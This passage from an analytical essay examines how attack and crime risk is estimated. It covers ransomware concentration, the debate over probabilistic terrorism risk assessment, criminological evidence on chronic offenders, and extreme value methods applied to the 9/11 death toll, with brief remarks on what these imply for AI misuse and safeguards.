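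Suppose a brand collects $100 million through 50 equally successful affiliates and its operators take 20%. The operators get $20 million and each affiliate gets $1.6 million. Counting by brand attributes the harm to one actor, while counting by who carried out each break-in divides it among 50. Brand totals can also hide concentration, because affiliates move between brands and one very productive affiliate could appear as a small part of several. Nobody can tell from these totals which error is more common.

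A group that takes a large share of the revenue may still be easy to replace. By Chainalysis's figures, ransom payments fell from $983 million in 2021 to $567 million in 2022, perhaps because of police action and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and then nearly doubled. LockBit never fully recovered after police took it down in 2024, yet Europol saw ransomware attacks increase steadily in 2025.

The ransomware data therefore count against the idea that ordinary crime is the work of many unconnected offenders. But they give little support to the rival view, which concerns people who might cause one enormous disaster. Ransomware groups look more like the "busy professionals" in the earlier table, who do most of the harm through many moderate crimes. AI could make crime more or less concentrated. It could let a scam compound replace its workers with software and grow, or let affiliates operate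 without the big ransomware brands. Europol already sees some sign of the second change, as leaked code and AI tools help criminals build their own ransomware.

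## The view that attack risk should not be read off a fitted curve

People who hold the two previous views disagree about which attackers contribute most to the expected annual harm, but they agree that this harm is worth estimating. Others think nobody can estimate it well enough to base decisions on the result, whichever side is right about the tail.

A curve fitted to past attacks describes how past attackers responded to past defences, and it may stop holding once the defences change. Attackers can look at the defences before they choose a target, so weak defences might make an attack more likely, whereas weak buildings don't make an earthquake more likely. This problem is separate from the statistical difficulty of fitting a tail to a few large attacks, and better records wouldn't remove it. It doesn't apply to every rare event. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts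 and can extend the relation between size and frequency to large impacts that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept this because asteroid impacts are purely physical.

### Estimates that change the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, direct this objection at a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security favoured:

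risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequences of success

This is close to the four-factor formula, with a single probability in place of the number of actors and their attempts. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and using the ranking has made it wrong. Another attacker has no idea what would work and tries whatever the defender rates as most likely to succeed, which makes even a random ranking come true.

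The chance of success also depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. An attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than one who doesn't. Someone planning to misuse AI, for example, could wait for the next model.

### An attacker who can check first

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with their central example. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, such as attacks on two different ports. Everyone agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there are no defences. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

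A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and advises the defender to protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead with it. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then

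- B protected heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- both protected lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

So following the conventional advice adds 36,000 expected deaths. Under the same assumptions, the choice with the fewest expected deaths depends on what the attacker can find out.

| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, B protected heavily | Expected deaths, both protected lightly |
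|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker picks A if both would work, as Brown and Cox assume. They recommend that a defender who doesn't know which row applies choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that option is protecting both ports lightly, because its worst case is 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000.

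Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will sometimes learn that neither works and give up. The number of attacks is lowest in that case, falling by 28%, but deaths are not, because the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can't find out anything.

AI misuse seems to fit the example well. Anyone can test a chatbot's safeguards in a few minutes by asking it for something, and can try another model if it refuses. The defender may not see the results of these tests.

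### When experts and novices share a table

Brown and Cox also imagine a record of 2,111 past attacks by elite and ordinary attackers. This example matters more if a few skilled people cause most of the harm.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

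Each group succeeds nearly twice as often with B as with A. A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If everyone then switches to B and the success rates hold, the same number of attacks will produce about 1,029 successes instead of 615.

The example is somewhat contrived. Elite attackers who knew that B worked 91% of the time would need a good reason to choose A in 1,000 cases out of 1,011, and that reason might also stop them from switching. But an AI company could easily make the same mistake. If it measured how often each kind of misuse succeeds without separating novices from experts, it could put its effort into the wrong safeguard.

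### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target and acquiring the pathogen, and a computer model combined these probabilities with casualty estimates.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work. Its 2008 report called it "a fundamental problem" to represent terrorists' decisions only as random variables, as one might for a natural disaster. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each decision from what terrorists want and what they can see of the defences. It also found mathematical errors, and a disease model that needed data nobody had for any pathogen on the list. It advised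 the department to fix these faults before basing decisions on the assessment. The department replied in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* that it greatly valued the council's input.

Five committee members used 9/11 to illustrate the main criticism in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that analysts using this method before the attacks would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is only partly fair, because any one of a thousand possible plots should get a small probability, and the total across all of them can still be large. The stronger criticism is that terrorists choose the plot that suits them best, so most of the probability may belong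 to a few plots that the experts rated no higher than the rest.

The committee concluded that probability theory was suited to the task and that no alternative was needed. But it wanted better models of the attacker, including game theory, which works out what each side would do in response to the other. Gerald Brown sat on the committee, so his later paper with Cox isn't independent support for its view.

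### The case for estimating anyway

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the department's approach. They accept that attackers adapt, but argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. Analysts can estimate the chance of each attack given today's defences, then estimate again when the defences change. If airlines fit equipment that protects planes from shoulder-fired missiles, for example, analysts should lower the probability that terrorists will try such missiles. They also note that analysts often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so a model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker can be wrong too.

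Absolute probabilities are hard to judge, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely. This may help a government decide which threat to tackle first, but not how much to spend. The National Research Council had criticised the 2006 assessment for reporting only relative risks.

Their best argument is that, without numbers, people can agree on the wording of an estimate while disagreeing about the risk. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, meant a 65% chance, but State Department staff had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

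Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown Brown and Cox's toy examples would scale to real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited an evaluation of a military system for forecasting crises. Simple models came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy, largely by predicting that whatever was happening would continue, but a model that only does this misses the start of every new conflict.

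Brown and Cox are right that updating a baseline doesn't help against an attacker who has private information. But one counterexample can't show how often the formula misleads. In the example of the two ports, the defender only needs to know that the attacker may be able to check plan B, not what the attacker will discover. The better answer of 576,000 lives is itself calculated from probabilities.

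### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar scepticism to AI. They distinguish three ways to justify a probability: from the record of similar events, from a reliable theory, or from a forecaster's judgement. They argue that there are no similar events and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the probability of this happening by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The 75th percentile estimate among the experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among the forecasters.

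Comparing track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the other is better. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone could make about catastrophes.

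Their argument only partly applies to misuse. They are mainly concerned with superintelligent AI and loss of control. Fraud, by contrast, has millions of past cases, and although fraudsters adapt, analysts get new figures every year and can correct their mistakes. With an AI-assisted pandemic, analysts would get no such feedback until it was too late. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology instead of the future systems people worry about.

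### The number inside the decision

A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a disaster still makes an assumption about it when deciding whether to fund a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth. Judged by expected harm, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above one in 500. A government that judges by expected harm and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance is lower than that.

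The same is true of the two ports. If the attacker either can check plan B or can't check anything, light protection for both gives fewer expected deaths only when the chance that the attacker can check is above 62.5%. A defender who chooses it below that threshold, because its worst case is better, accepts up to 60,000 more expected deaths. This may be reasonable, but it is still a judgement about how likely the worse cases are and how many more expected deaths are worth accepting to avoid them.

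A rough range of estimates can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose people disagree about the disaster's yearly chance, with estimates from one in 100 to one in 100,000. If the safeguard cost $1 million, it would pay for itself at any chance above one in 500,000, so all of them should support it. At $100 billion, the chance would have to be above one in five, so all of them should oppose it. At $1 billion, the decision depends on whose estimate is right, and the sceptics' doubts about the estimates matter most in cases like this.

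Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. It's a good question, because a requirement that tests policies only against a negligible risk will favour people who think the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They think nobody can estimate the size of that risk, and their claim that restrictions would probably increase it needs its own evidence.

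### Planning without a forecast

Sceptics would spend less effort on predicting attacks and more on limiting the damage. In scenario planning, which insurers also use when they have few records, planners assume that a particular attack happens and work out what would fail. Brown and Cox give the example of an electricity grid. The chance that someone attacks a given substation matters less than whether losing it would cause a blackout like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. Engineers can study that without knowing who might attack or why, and extra capacity would also help after a storm or an accident.

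They call this resilience, the ability of a system to keep working through a disruption or recover quickly. They also want owners to have a financial reason to invest in resilience, and warn that government-backed terrorism insurance can weaken that incentive and leave attackers with more attractive targets.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the current version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them away from dangerous people. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

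The neglect may be ending. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Much work remains, since Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

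Resilience works better against some harms than others. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. Faster vaccines and better hospitals would save many lives in an engineered pandemic, but they would come too late for some people. So someone who accepts every doubt about the estimates could still want to spend heavily on stopping a few capable attackers.

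## How concentrated crime is among offenders

Spending heavily to stop a few dangerous people makes most sense if a few people cause most of the harm and someone can identify them in time. Criminologists have tested both ideas on ordinary crime for more than fifty years. They have strong evidence that a minority of offenders commit most recorded offences, but they know much less about who causes the most harm. Their attempts to identify the worst offenders in advance have mostly been disappointing.

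### Six percent of boys, or 18% of offenders

The best-known result comes from Philadelphia. In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues studied 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in the city from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. They counted every offence for which the police recorded a contact. About 35% of the boys had at least one contact, and 627 had five or more. These "chronic" offenders accounted for 5,305 of the 10,214 offences, or 52%.

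In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II*, Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1984) repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in 1958. Chronic offenders were 7.5% of the boys and accounted for 61% of the offences.

People usually cite the first study for the finding that 6% of boys committed half the crime. The same 627 boys were 18% of those who had any police contact, which makes crime look much less concentrated. The percentages differ because the 6% is a share of all the boys, including the two thirds who never had a contact.

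The same gap appears in a 2017 systematic review by criminologists at the University of Cincinnati. They found 73 studies of how offences are distributed among people and based their estimates on the 30 that gave more than one point on the distribution. The most active 10% of a population accounted for about 66% of crime, while the most active 10% of offenders accounted for about 41%. The two estimates draw on partly different studies, but the main reason for the gap is that most people commit no recorded crime. Including them makes the top 10% a larger group without adding any offences. In Philadelphia, the top 10% of all boys would have been the top 29% of offenders.

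The review also reports that the top 20% of offenders commit about 58% of crime, not the 80% commonly claimed. The share reaches roughly 80% only for the top 20% of a whole population. In the Pareto formula introduced earlier, a 41% share for the top 10% of offenders corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.6. The top 1% of offenders would then commit about 17% of offences, which is far from a majority.

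### Frequent offenders and serious offences

In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) linked national registers for 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted convictions for violent crime, excluding sexual offences, from 1973 to 2004. Of the people studied, 93,642 (3.9%) had at least one conviction. The 1% in the title are the 24,342 people with three or more, who made up 26% of the violent offenders.

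The study also separates out aggravated violence, meaning murder, manslaughter, aggravated assault and aggravated robbery. The last column below follows from its counts.

| Violent convictions per person | Share of offenders | Share of all violent convictions | Share of aggravated convictions | Part of the group's convictions that were aggravated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 74.0% | 36.8% | 40.5% | 65% |
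| 3 to 10 | 23.0% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 57% |
| 11 or more | 3.0% | 19.8% | 17.0% | 50% |

People with only one or two convictions still account for more than a third of all convictions for violent crime. Their share of aggravated violence is larger than their share of violence overall. The most persistent group's share is smaller, because only half of its convictions were for aggravated crimes.

The people who offend most often aren't necessarily the people who commit the worst offences. The most persistent offenders were still more dangerous individually, averaging 8.3 aggravated convictions each, compared with 0.8 for people with one or two violent convictions. But the less persistent group was 25 times as large, so it had more aggravated convictions in total.

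Prison sentences may explain part of this pattern. Someone who commits a murder at 20 may spend the next decade in prison, with few chances to add more convictions. Falk and colleagues had no data on time served, so they couldn't tell how many people had only one or two convictions for this reason.

In Philadelphia, the chronic offenders did commit more than their share of the most serious crimes. Those born in 1945 accounted for 52% of all offences but 71% of the homicides and 82% of the robberies. Those born in 1958 accounted for 73% of the robberies and 61% of the homicides, though the homicide figure was no higher than their share of all offences. Definitions may explain some of the difference from Sweden. The Philadelphia studies counted every kind of offence, so they compared boys with long records to many boys whom the police had stopped once for something trivial, whereas the Swedish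 study compared violent offenders with one another.

Lawsuits against the Chicago police measure severity in money. According to the American Economic Association, the 1% of officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times the number of payouts in civil rights cases and four times the total damages. They cost the city more because they generated more payouts, while the average payout was, if anything, slightly smaller.

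Legal categories are a crude measure of harm, since one murder and one aggravated assault count the same. None of these studies gives the share of all harm that the most harmful offenders cause, but they do show how many convictions the most frequent offenders have. The most convicted person in the Swedish data had 80 of the 234,383 violent convictions, or 0.03%. The 1,130 people with 16 or more were 1.2% of offenders and had 11% of the convictions. Nobody had nearly as many convictions as thousands of other offenders combined, perhaps because each offence takes time and brings a risk of prison. Those constraints don't limit the damage from a single act, and the number of deaths per terrorist attack varies far more than the number of convictions per person.

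### How much concentration comes from luck

Offences would look concentrated even if everyone were equally likely to commit them, because some people would happen to commit several and others none. If everyone offends at the same average rate λ and the offences are independent of one another, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k offences) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The share of the most active 10% then depends only on the average number of offences per person.

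| Average offences per person | Share of the top 10% if everyone has the same rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 100% |

Rarer offences look more concentrated. In the last row, fewer than 10% of people commit any offence, so the top 10% must account for all the offences.

The Philadelphia data pass this test easily. The boys born in 1945 averaged 1.03 offences each. If they had all had the same rate, about 41 of them would have reached five offences, but 627 did. The most active 6.3% would have accounted for 21% of the offences instead of 52%. The boys' rates therefore did differ, but the 52% should be compared with the 21% expected by chance rather than with 6%.

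When events are rarer, chance, rather than real differences between people, can explain more of their concentration. In *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) examined 2,566 use-of-force complaints among 11,283 Chicago officers over five years. The top 2% of officers received 26.2% of the complaints. When they assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2% still received 18.3%. They write that some of the officers regarded as bad apples may just have been unlucky.

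Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, illustrate the problem with an example in which ten crimes are spread evenly over ten places. If five of the crimes are removed at random, half the places have all the crime, although nothing about the places has changed. They propose comparing the data with the most even distribution possible for that number of crimes, and say the same correction could be useful in research on offenders. Data can show concentration more easily by this standard than by comparison with a random distribution, because chance alone usually produces some unevenness.

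Even when crime is concentrated well beyond chance, we can infer little from that about the cause. Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Compared to what* that wealth, city sizes and earthquake energy are also concentrated, and that in one Irish deer herd 3% of the males had 73% of the successful matings. They conclude that crime is not unusually concentrated by comparison.

### Offenders who don't get caught

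Police records cover only the offences that the police connect to someone. Researchers who estimate offending from arrests often assume that every offender has the same risk of arrest for each crime. Blumstein and Cohen call this a strong assumption, because it ignores the possibility of professionals who offend often and are rarely caught.

Suppose a clumsy burglar commits ten burglaries a year and the police solve 20% of them, while a professional commits 100 and the police solve 1%. The clumsy burglar has two arrests a year and the professional has one. The clumsy burglar would look more active in arrest records, although the professional commits ten times as many burglaries. This makes crime look less concentrated than it is. The bias can also go the other way if the police watch offenders they already know more closely and so record more of their crimes.

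Asking offenders about their crimes avoids this problem but creates others. In the late 1970s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed about 2,200 prison and jail inmates in California, Michigan and Texas. *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982) reports that half of the inmates who admitted to robbery had committed fewer than five robberies a year, while 10% had committed more than 87. Of those who admitted to burglary, half had committed fewer than six burglaries a year, while 10% had committed more than 230.

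The crime rates that inmates reported are far more unequal than the conviction data, but the most extreme answers are the hardest to believe. *The Rand Inmate Survey*, Visher's reanalysis of the responses, found that about 28% of convicted robbers and 30% of convicted burglars denied committing any such crime in the year or two before their arrest. Others may have exaggerated to look tough. Only 56% of inmates passed a check against official records, although some mismatches came from gaps in the records. Everyone in the survey had been caught, so it leaves out the most successful offenders.

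### Predicting who will offend most

Wolfgang's team identified the chronic offenders after their records were complete, but a court or the police would need to identify them much earlier. Blumstein and Graddy argue in *Prevalence and Recidivism in Index Arrests* that imprisoning the worst offenders is a workable response if a few people commit most crimes, but inherently ineffective if many people each commit a few. Even in the first case, imprisonment works only if the courts can tell who the worst offenders are.

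The RAND researchers proposed a policy called selective incapacitation, which gives longer sentences to predicted high-rate offenders and shorter ones to everyone else. They relied on a simple model. Compared with a world without prison, offenders still commit a fraction

1 / (1 + λqJS)

of their crimes, where λ is the number of crimes they commit per year when free, q the chance of arrest and conviction for each crime, J the chance that a conviction leads to prison, and S the average time served in years. With q = 3%, J = 50% and S = 2 years, prison cuts the crimes of someone who would commit ten a year by 23%. The same policy cuts the crimes of someone who would commit 30 a year by 47%, and of someone who would commit two by only 6%. Prison space therefore prevents more crime when it holds high-rate offenders.

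To find them, Greenwood and Abrahamse gave each inmate one point for each of seven facts:

- a previous conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the previous two years spent in custody
- a conviction before age 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- use of heroin or barbiturates in the previous two years
- use of the same drugs as a juvenile
- employment for less than half of the previous two years

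In California, convicted robbers who scored at least four points reported an average of 31 robberies a year, compared with about two for those who scored one or zero. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that selective sentencing could cut robbery in California by 15% while using 5% less prison space for robbers. In Texas, where inmates reported far fewer crimes, a 10% cut would have needed 30% more prison space.

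The averages hid many wrong predictions. Only 45% of the inmates whom the scale classed as high-rate offenders actually were, according to a calculation that Visher cites. The researchers had defined high-rate offenders as the top 25%, so picking inmates at random would have been right 25% of the time. The crimes that the scale predicted were also ones the inmates had already committed, and nobody had tested it on a separate sample. *Predicting the Career Criminal*, a later test of the scale, noted that no large replication had supported it.

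Greenwood himself became more doubtful. In *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, Greenwood and Turner (1987) examined later arrests in two samples, one of them 2,700 men who had been in California Youth Authority custody. They concluded that arrest rates alone can't accurately identify high-rate offenders, either in advance or afterwards.

One reason may be that some chronic offenders continued only by chance. Blumstein and Moitra (1980), in *Identification of 'Career Criminals' from 'Chronic Offenders' in a Cohort*, reanalysed Wolfgang's data and found that, among boys who persisted, those with longer records were no more likely to offend again. Suppose everyone in a group of persistent offenders has the same 75% chance of committing another offence after each one. They will commit an average of three more offences each, but 18% of them will commit six or more and account for 53% of the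 group's further offences. In such a group, locking up the people with the longest records at any moment would prevent no more crime per person than locking up any of the others.

The Swedish figures are more encouraging, because a long record of violence did identify people who were likely to continue. In Sweden, 44% of people with one violent conviction received another, compared with 68% of those with three and about 90% of those with eleven. *Delinquency Careers*, which draws on cohorts in London, Wisconsin and Oregon, puts the chance of reoffending at about 80% for people with six or more police contacts, and also gives more reason to think they can be found early. Records seem good for telling persistent offenders from people who offend once, but less reliable for ranking the persistent offenders.

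Even so, if Sweden had stopped everyone from offending again after a third violent conviction, it would have prevented only 53% of all violent convictions. It would have had to intervene with 24,342 people, about a third of whom received no further conviction anyway.

Targeting likely offenders prevents much less harm when predictions are weaker. In hindsight, the 10% of Chicago officers with the most force complaints received 70% of them. But when Chalfin and Kaplan simulated substituting average officers for the 10% who had the most complaints early in their careers, complaints over ten years fell by only 6%.

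### From criminal records to AI misuse

An AI company measuring how concentrated misuse is has to decide whether to count all users or only misusers. If one user in 1,000 ever tries to misuse a model, 0.1% of users account for all the misuse, even if every misuser is equally active. It is more informative to measure how much of the misuse the most active misusers commit. Serious misuse is rare, so the company should compare its concentration with what chance alone would produce. Companies also see accounts rather than people, so one fraudster with 50 accounts would look like 50 minor offenders, and a gang that shares a login would look like one very active offender.

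Online offending could be more concentrated than burglary or assault because software lets one person commit more offences in the same time. Eck and colleagues cite research showing that a few people produced much of the misogyny on Twitter, where posting again takes almost no effort. The seven people whose phone numbers let customers open 49 million accounts operated on a scale that no burglar could. The 41% share for the top tenth of offenders may therefore be too low for automated fraud.

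The criminal records are much less informative about disasters. They cover thousands of people who offended repeatedly, whereas someone planning mass murder may act only once and have no earlier offences. Greenwood and Abrahamse left murder and sexual offences out of their detailed analysis partly because earlier research had found these crimes extremely difficult to predict, since each offender commits so few.

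Prediction is even harder because attackers are rare. A high score on the RAND scale multiplied the odds that an inmate was a high-rate offender by about two and a half. If one user in 10,000 was planning a serious attack, and a company had an equally informative warning sign, only about one in 4,000 flagged users would be planning one. Even if the sign multiplied the odds by 1,000, roughly ten of every eleven flagged users would not be planning a serious attack.

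Companies have one advantage over the police, which is that they can see preparation. Someone who plans a single attack may first ask a model hundreds of questions, and those requests could reveal far more than a criminal record. But a careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, or ask an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company would see them.

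## How extreme value methods estimate the largest attacks and losses

Criminal records mostly describe people who offend often, so they reveal little about how bad the worst single attack could be. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Engineers with only fifty years of records use it to work out how high a sea wall must be to withstand a flood that comes once in a thousand years. It rests on two theorems about very large values, which apply to flood levels, insurance claims and deaths alike. (Researchers have also applied them to rare harmful outputs of language models, a subject for later.)

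In their basic form, both theorems assume that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Attackers who adapt to the defences violate this assumption, so the results describe past attacks better than future ones.

### Three shapes for the largest value

Let F(x) be the chance that one event is no larger than x. The chance that none of n independent events is larger than x is then F(x)^n. The size of the largest event usually grows with n, so the theorem about maxima concerns its distribution after rescaling. Rescaling means subtracting one number and dividing by another, both chosen according to n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that fixed distribution must be one of three types, called Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull.

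The Fréchet type is easy to derive from a Pareto distribution. Let the minimum size be 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−α), and divide the largest of n events by n^(1/α). The chance that the result is at most x is

(1 − x^(−α)/n)^n

As n grows, this approaches exp(−x^(−α)), the Fréchet distribution. It has the same α, so the largest event is as heavy-tailed as the individual events. The types differ most in how they behave as the data grow.

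| Type | Example | Effect of ten times as many events on the typical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Pareto | Multiplies it by 10^(1/α), or about 5 when α = 1.4 |
| Gumbel | Exponential | Adds about 2.3 times the average event |
| Weibull | Any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely | Cuts its distance from 100 to about a tenth |

A single formula covers all three types:

exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

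The shape parameter ξ is positive for the Fréchet type, where it equals 1/α, and negative for the Weibull type, which has a hard upper limit. The formula becomes the Gumbel distribution as ξ approaches zero.

The lognormal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, so in theory its ξ is zero. But its maxima approach the Gumbel shape so slowly that a fit to a realistic dataset often gives a positive ξ, as it would for a power law. So even with the theorem, it is still difficult to tell a lognormal from a power law.

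### Excesses over a threshold

A fit to maxima wastes data. Forty years of terrorism provide only forty annual maxima, and a year with two terrible attacks counts the same as a year with one. Most analysts therefore use the other theorem, which concerns every event above a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which such events exceed the threshold approximately follows

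P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, where ξ is the same shape parameter as before and σ sets the scale of the excesses. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed u − σ/ξ. The ordinary Pareto distribution is the special case σ = ξu.

The approximation improves as the threshold rises, but the theorem doesn't specify how high is high enough. In practice an analyst works through five steps:

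1. Choose a threshold. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit. If it is too high, few events remain and the estimate becomes very uncertain.
2. Find the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable.
3. Check the fit, for example by plotting the average excess against the threshold. The plot should be a straight line wherever the generalised Pareto holds and the mean is finite.
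4. Extrapolate, by multiplying the number of events above the threshold by the fitted chance that one of them exceeds the size of interest.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. This means drawing many new datasets at random from the original events, with repeats allowed, and repeating the calculation on each.

The bootstrap shows how much the estimate depends on which events happened to occur, but it can't add a kind of event that has never occurred.

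If the tail is a pure power law, α is the only thing left to estimate, and the Hill estimator does this with a short formula. For k events above the threshold u,

α ≈ k / Σ ln(x/u)

where the sum runs over those k events. (In the usual version, u is the next largest event.) Suppose five losses exceed $1 million, at $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so α is about 0.88. If the largest loss had been $200 million instead, α would be about 0.63. The standard error is roughly α/√k, which is 45% of the estimate with five events and 10% with a hundred.

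### How surprising 9/11 was

Terrorism has one of the best records for testing these methods. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, asked whether an attack as large as 9/11 was an outlier or could have been expected from the record of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and for 9/11 they counted only the 2,749 deaths in New York. They then removed 9/11 from the data. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

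To choose the threshold, they fitted a power law above each possible value and kept the value that gave the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The result was a threshold of ten deaths and a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1, so the tail exponent α is 1.4.

Their result is easy to reproduce approximately by hand. The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths has at least 2,749 is

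(2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.00038

or about one in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, so the expected number as large as 9/11 is 994 × 0.00038, or about 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%. With α = 1.5 it would be 20%, and with α = 1.3 it would be 49%.

Lowering the threshold to one death while keeping the same exponent also reduces the estimate, to 18%, because the power law then predicts that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when 7.5% did.

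Clauset and Woodard ran 10,000 bootstraps for each of several curves, including the stretched exponential, which declines faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
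| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

They concluded that an attack the size of 9/11 had an 11–35% chance of happening over the forty years, and that 9/11 was not an outlier. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, but an attack of this size was a realistic possibility on all of them. Spread evenly over the period, the chance was 0.3% to 1.1% a year.

This range comes more from the choice of curve than from the choice of data. The power-law estimate rose to 53% with the Global Terrorism Database instead. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the estimate was 56%. For attacks in economically developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% or 23%, depending on the threshold.

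A tail this heavy can make an enormous attack unsurprising, but smaller attacks still account for most of the expected deaths. With α = 1.4, attacks at least as large as 9/11 account for about 11% of the expected deaths from all attacks that kill ten or more people. The deadliest 1% of attacks that kill ten or more account for about 27%.

### Objections to the estimate

The journal published six responses in 2013, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. In the most damaging one, Reich and Porter fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same data, again without 9/11.

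| Threshold | Attacks above it | Fitted ξ | Chance of an attack the size of 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

(There are 853 attacks in the first row instead of 994 because it leaves out attacks with exactly ten deaths.)

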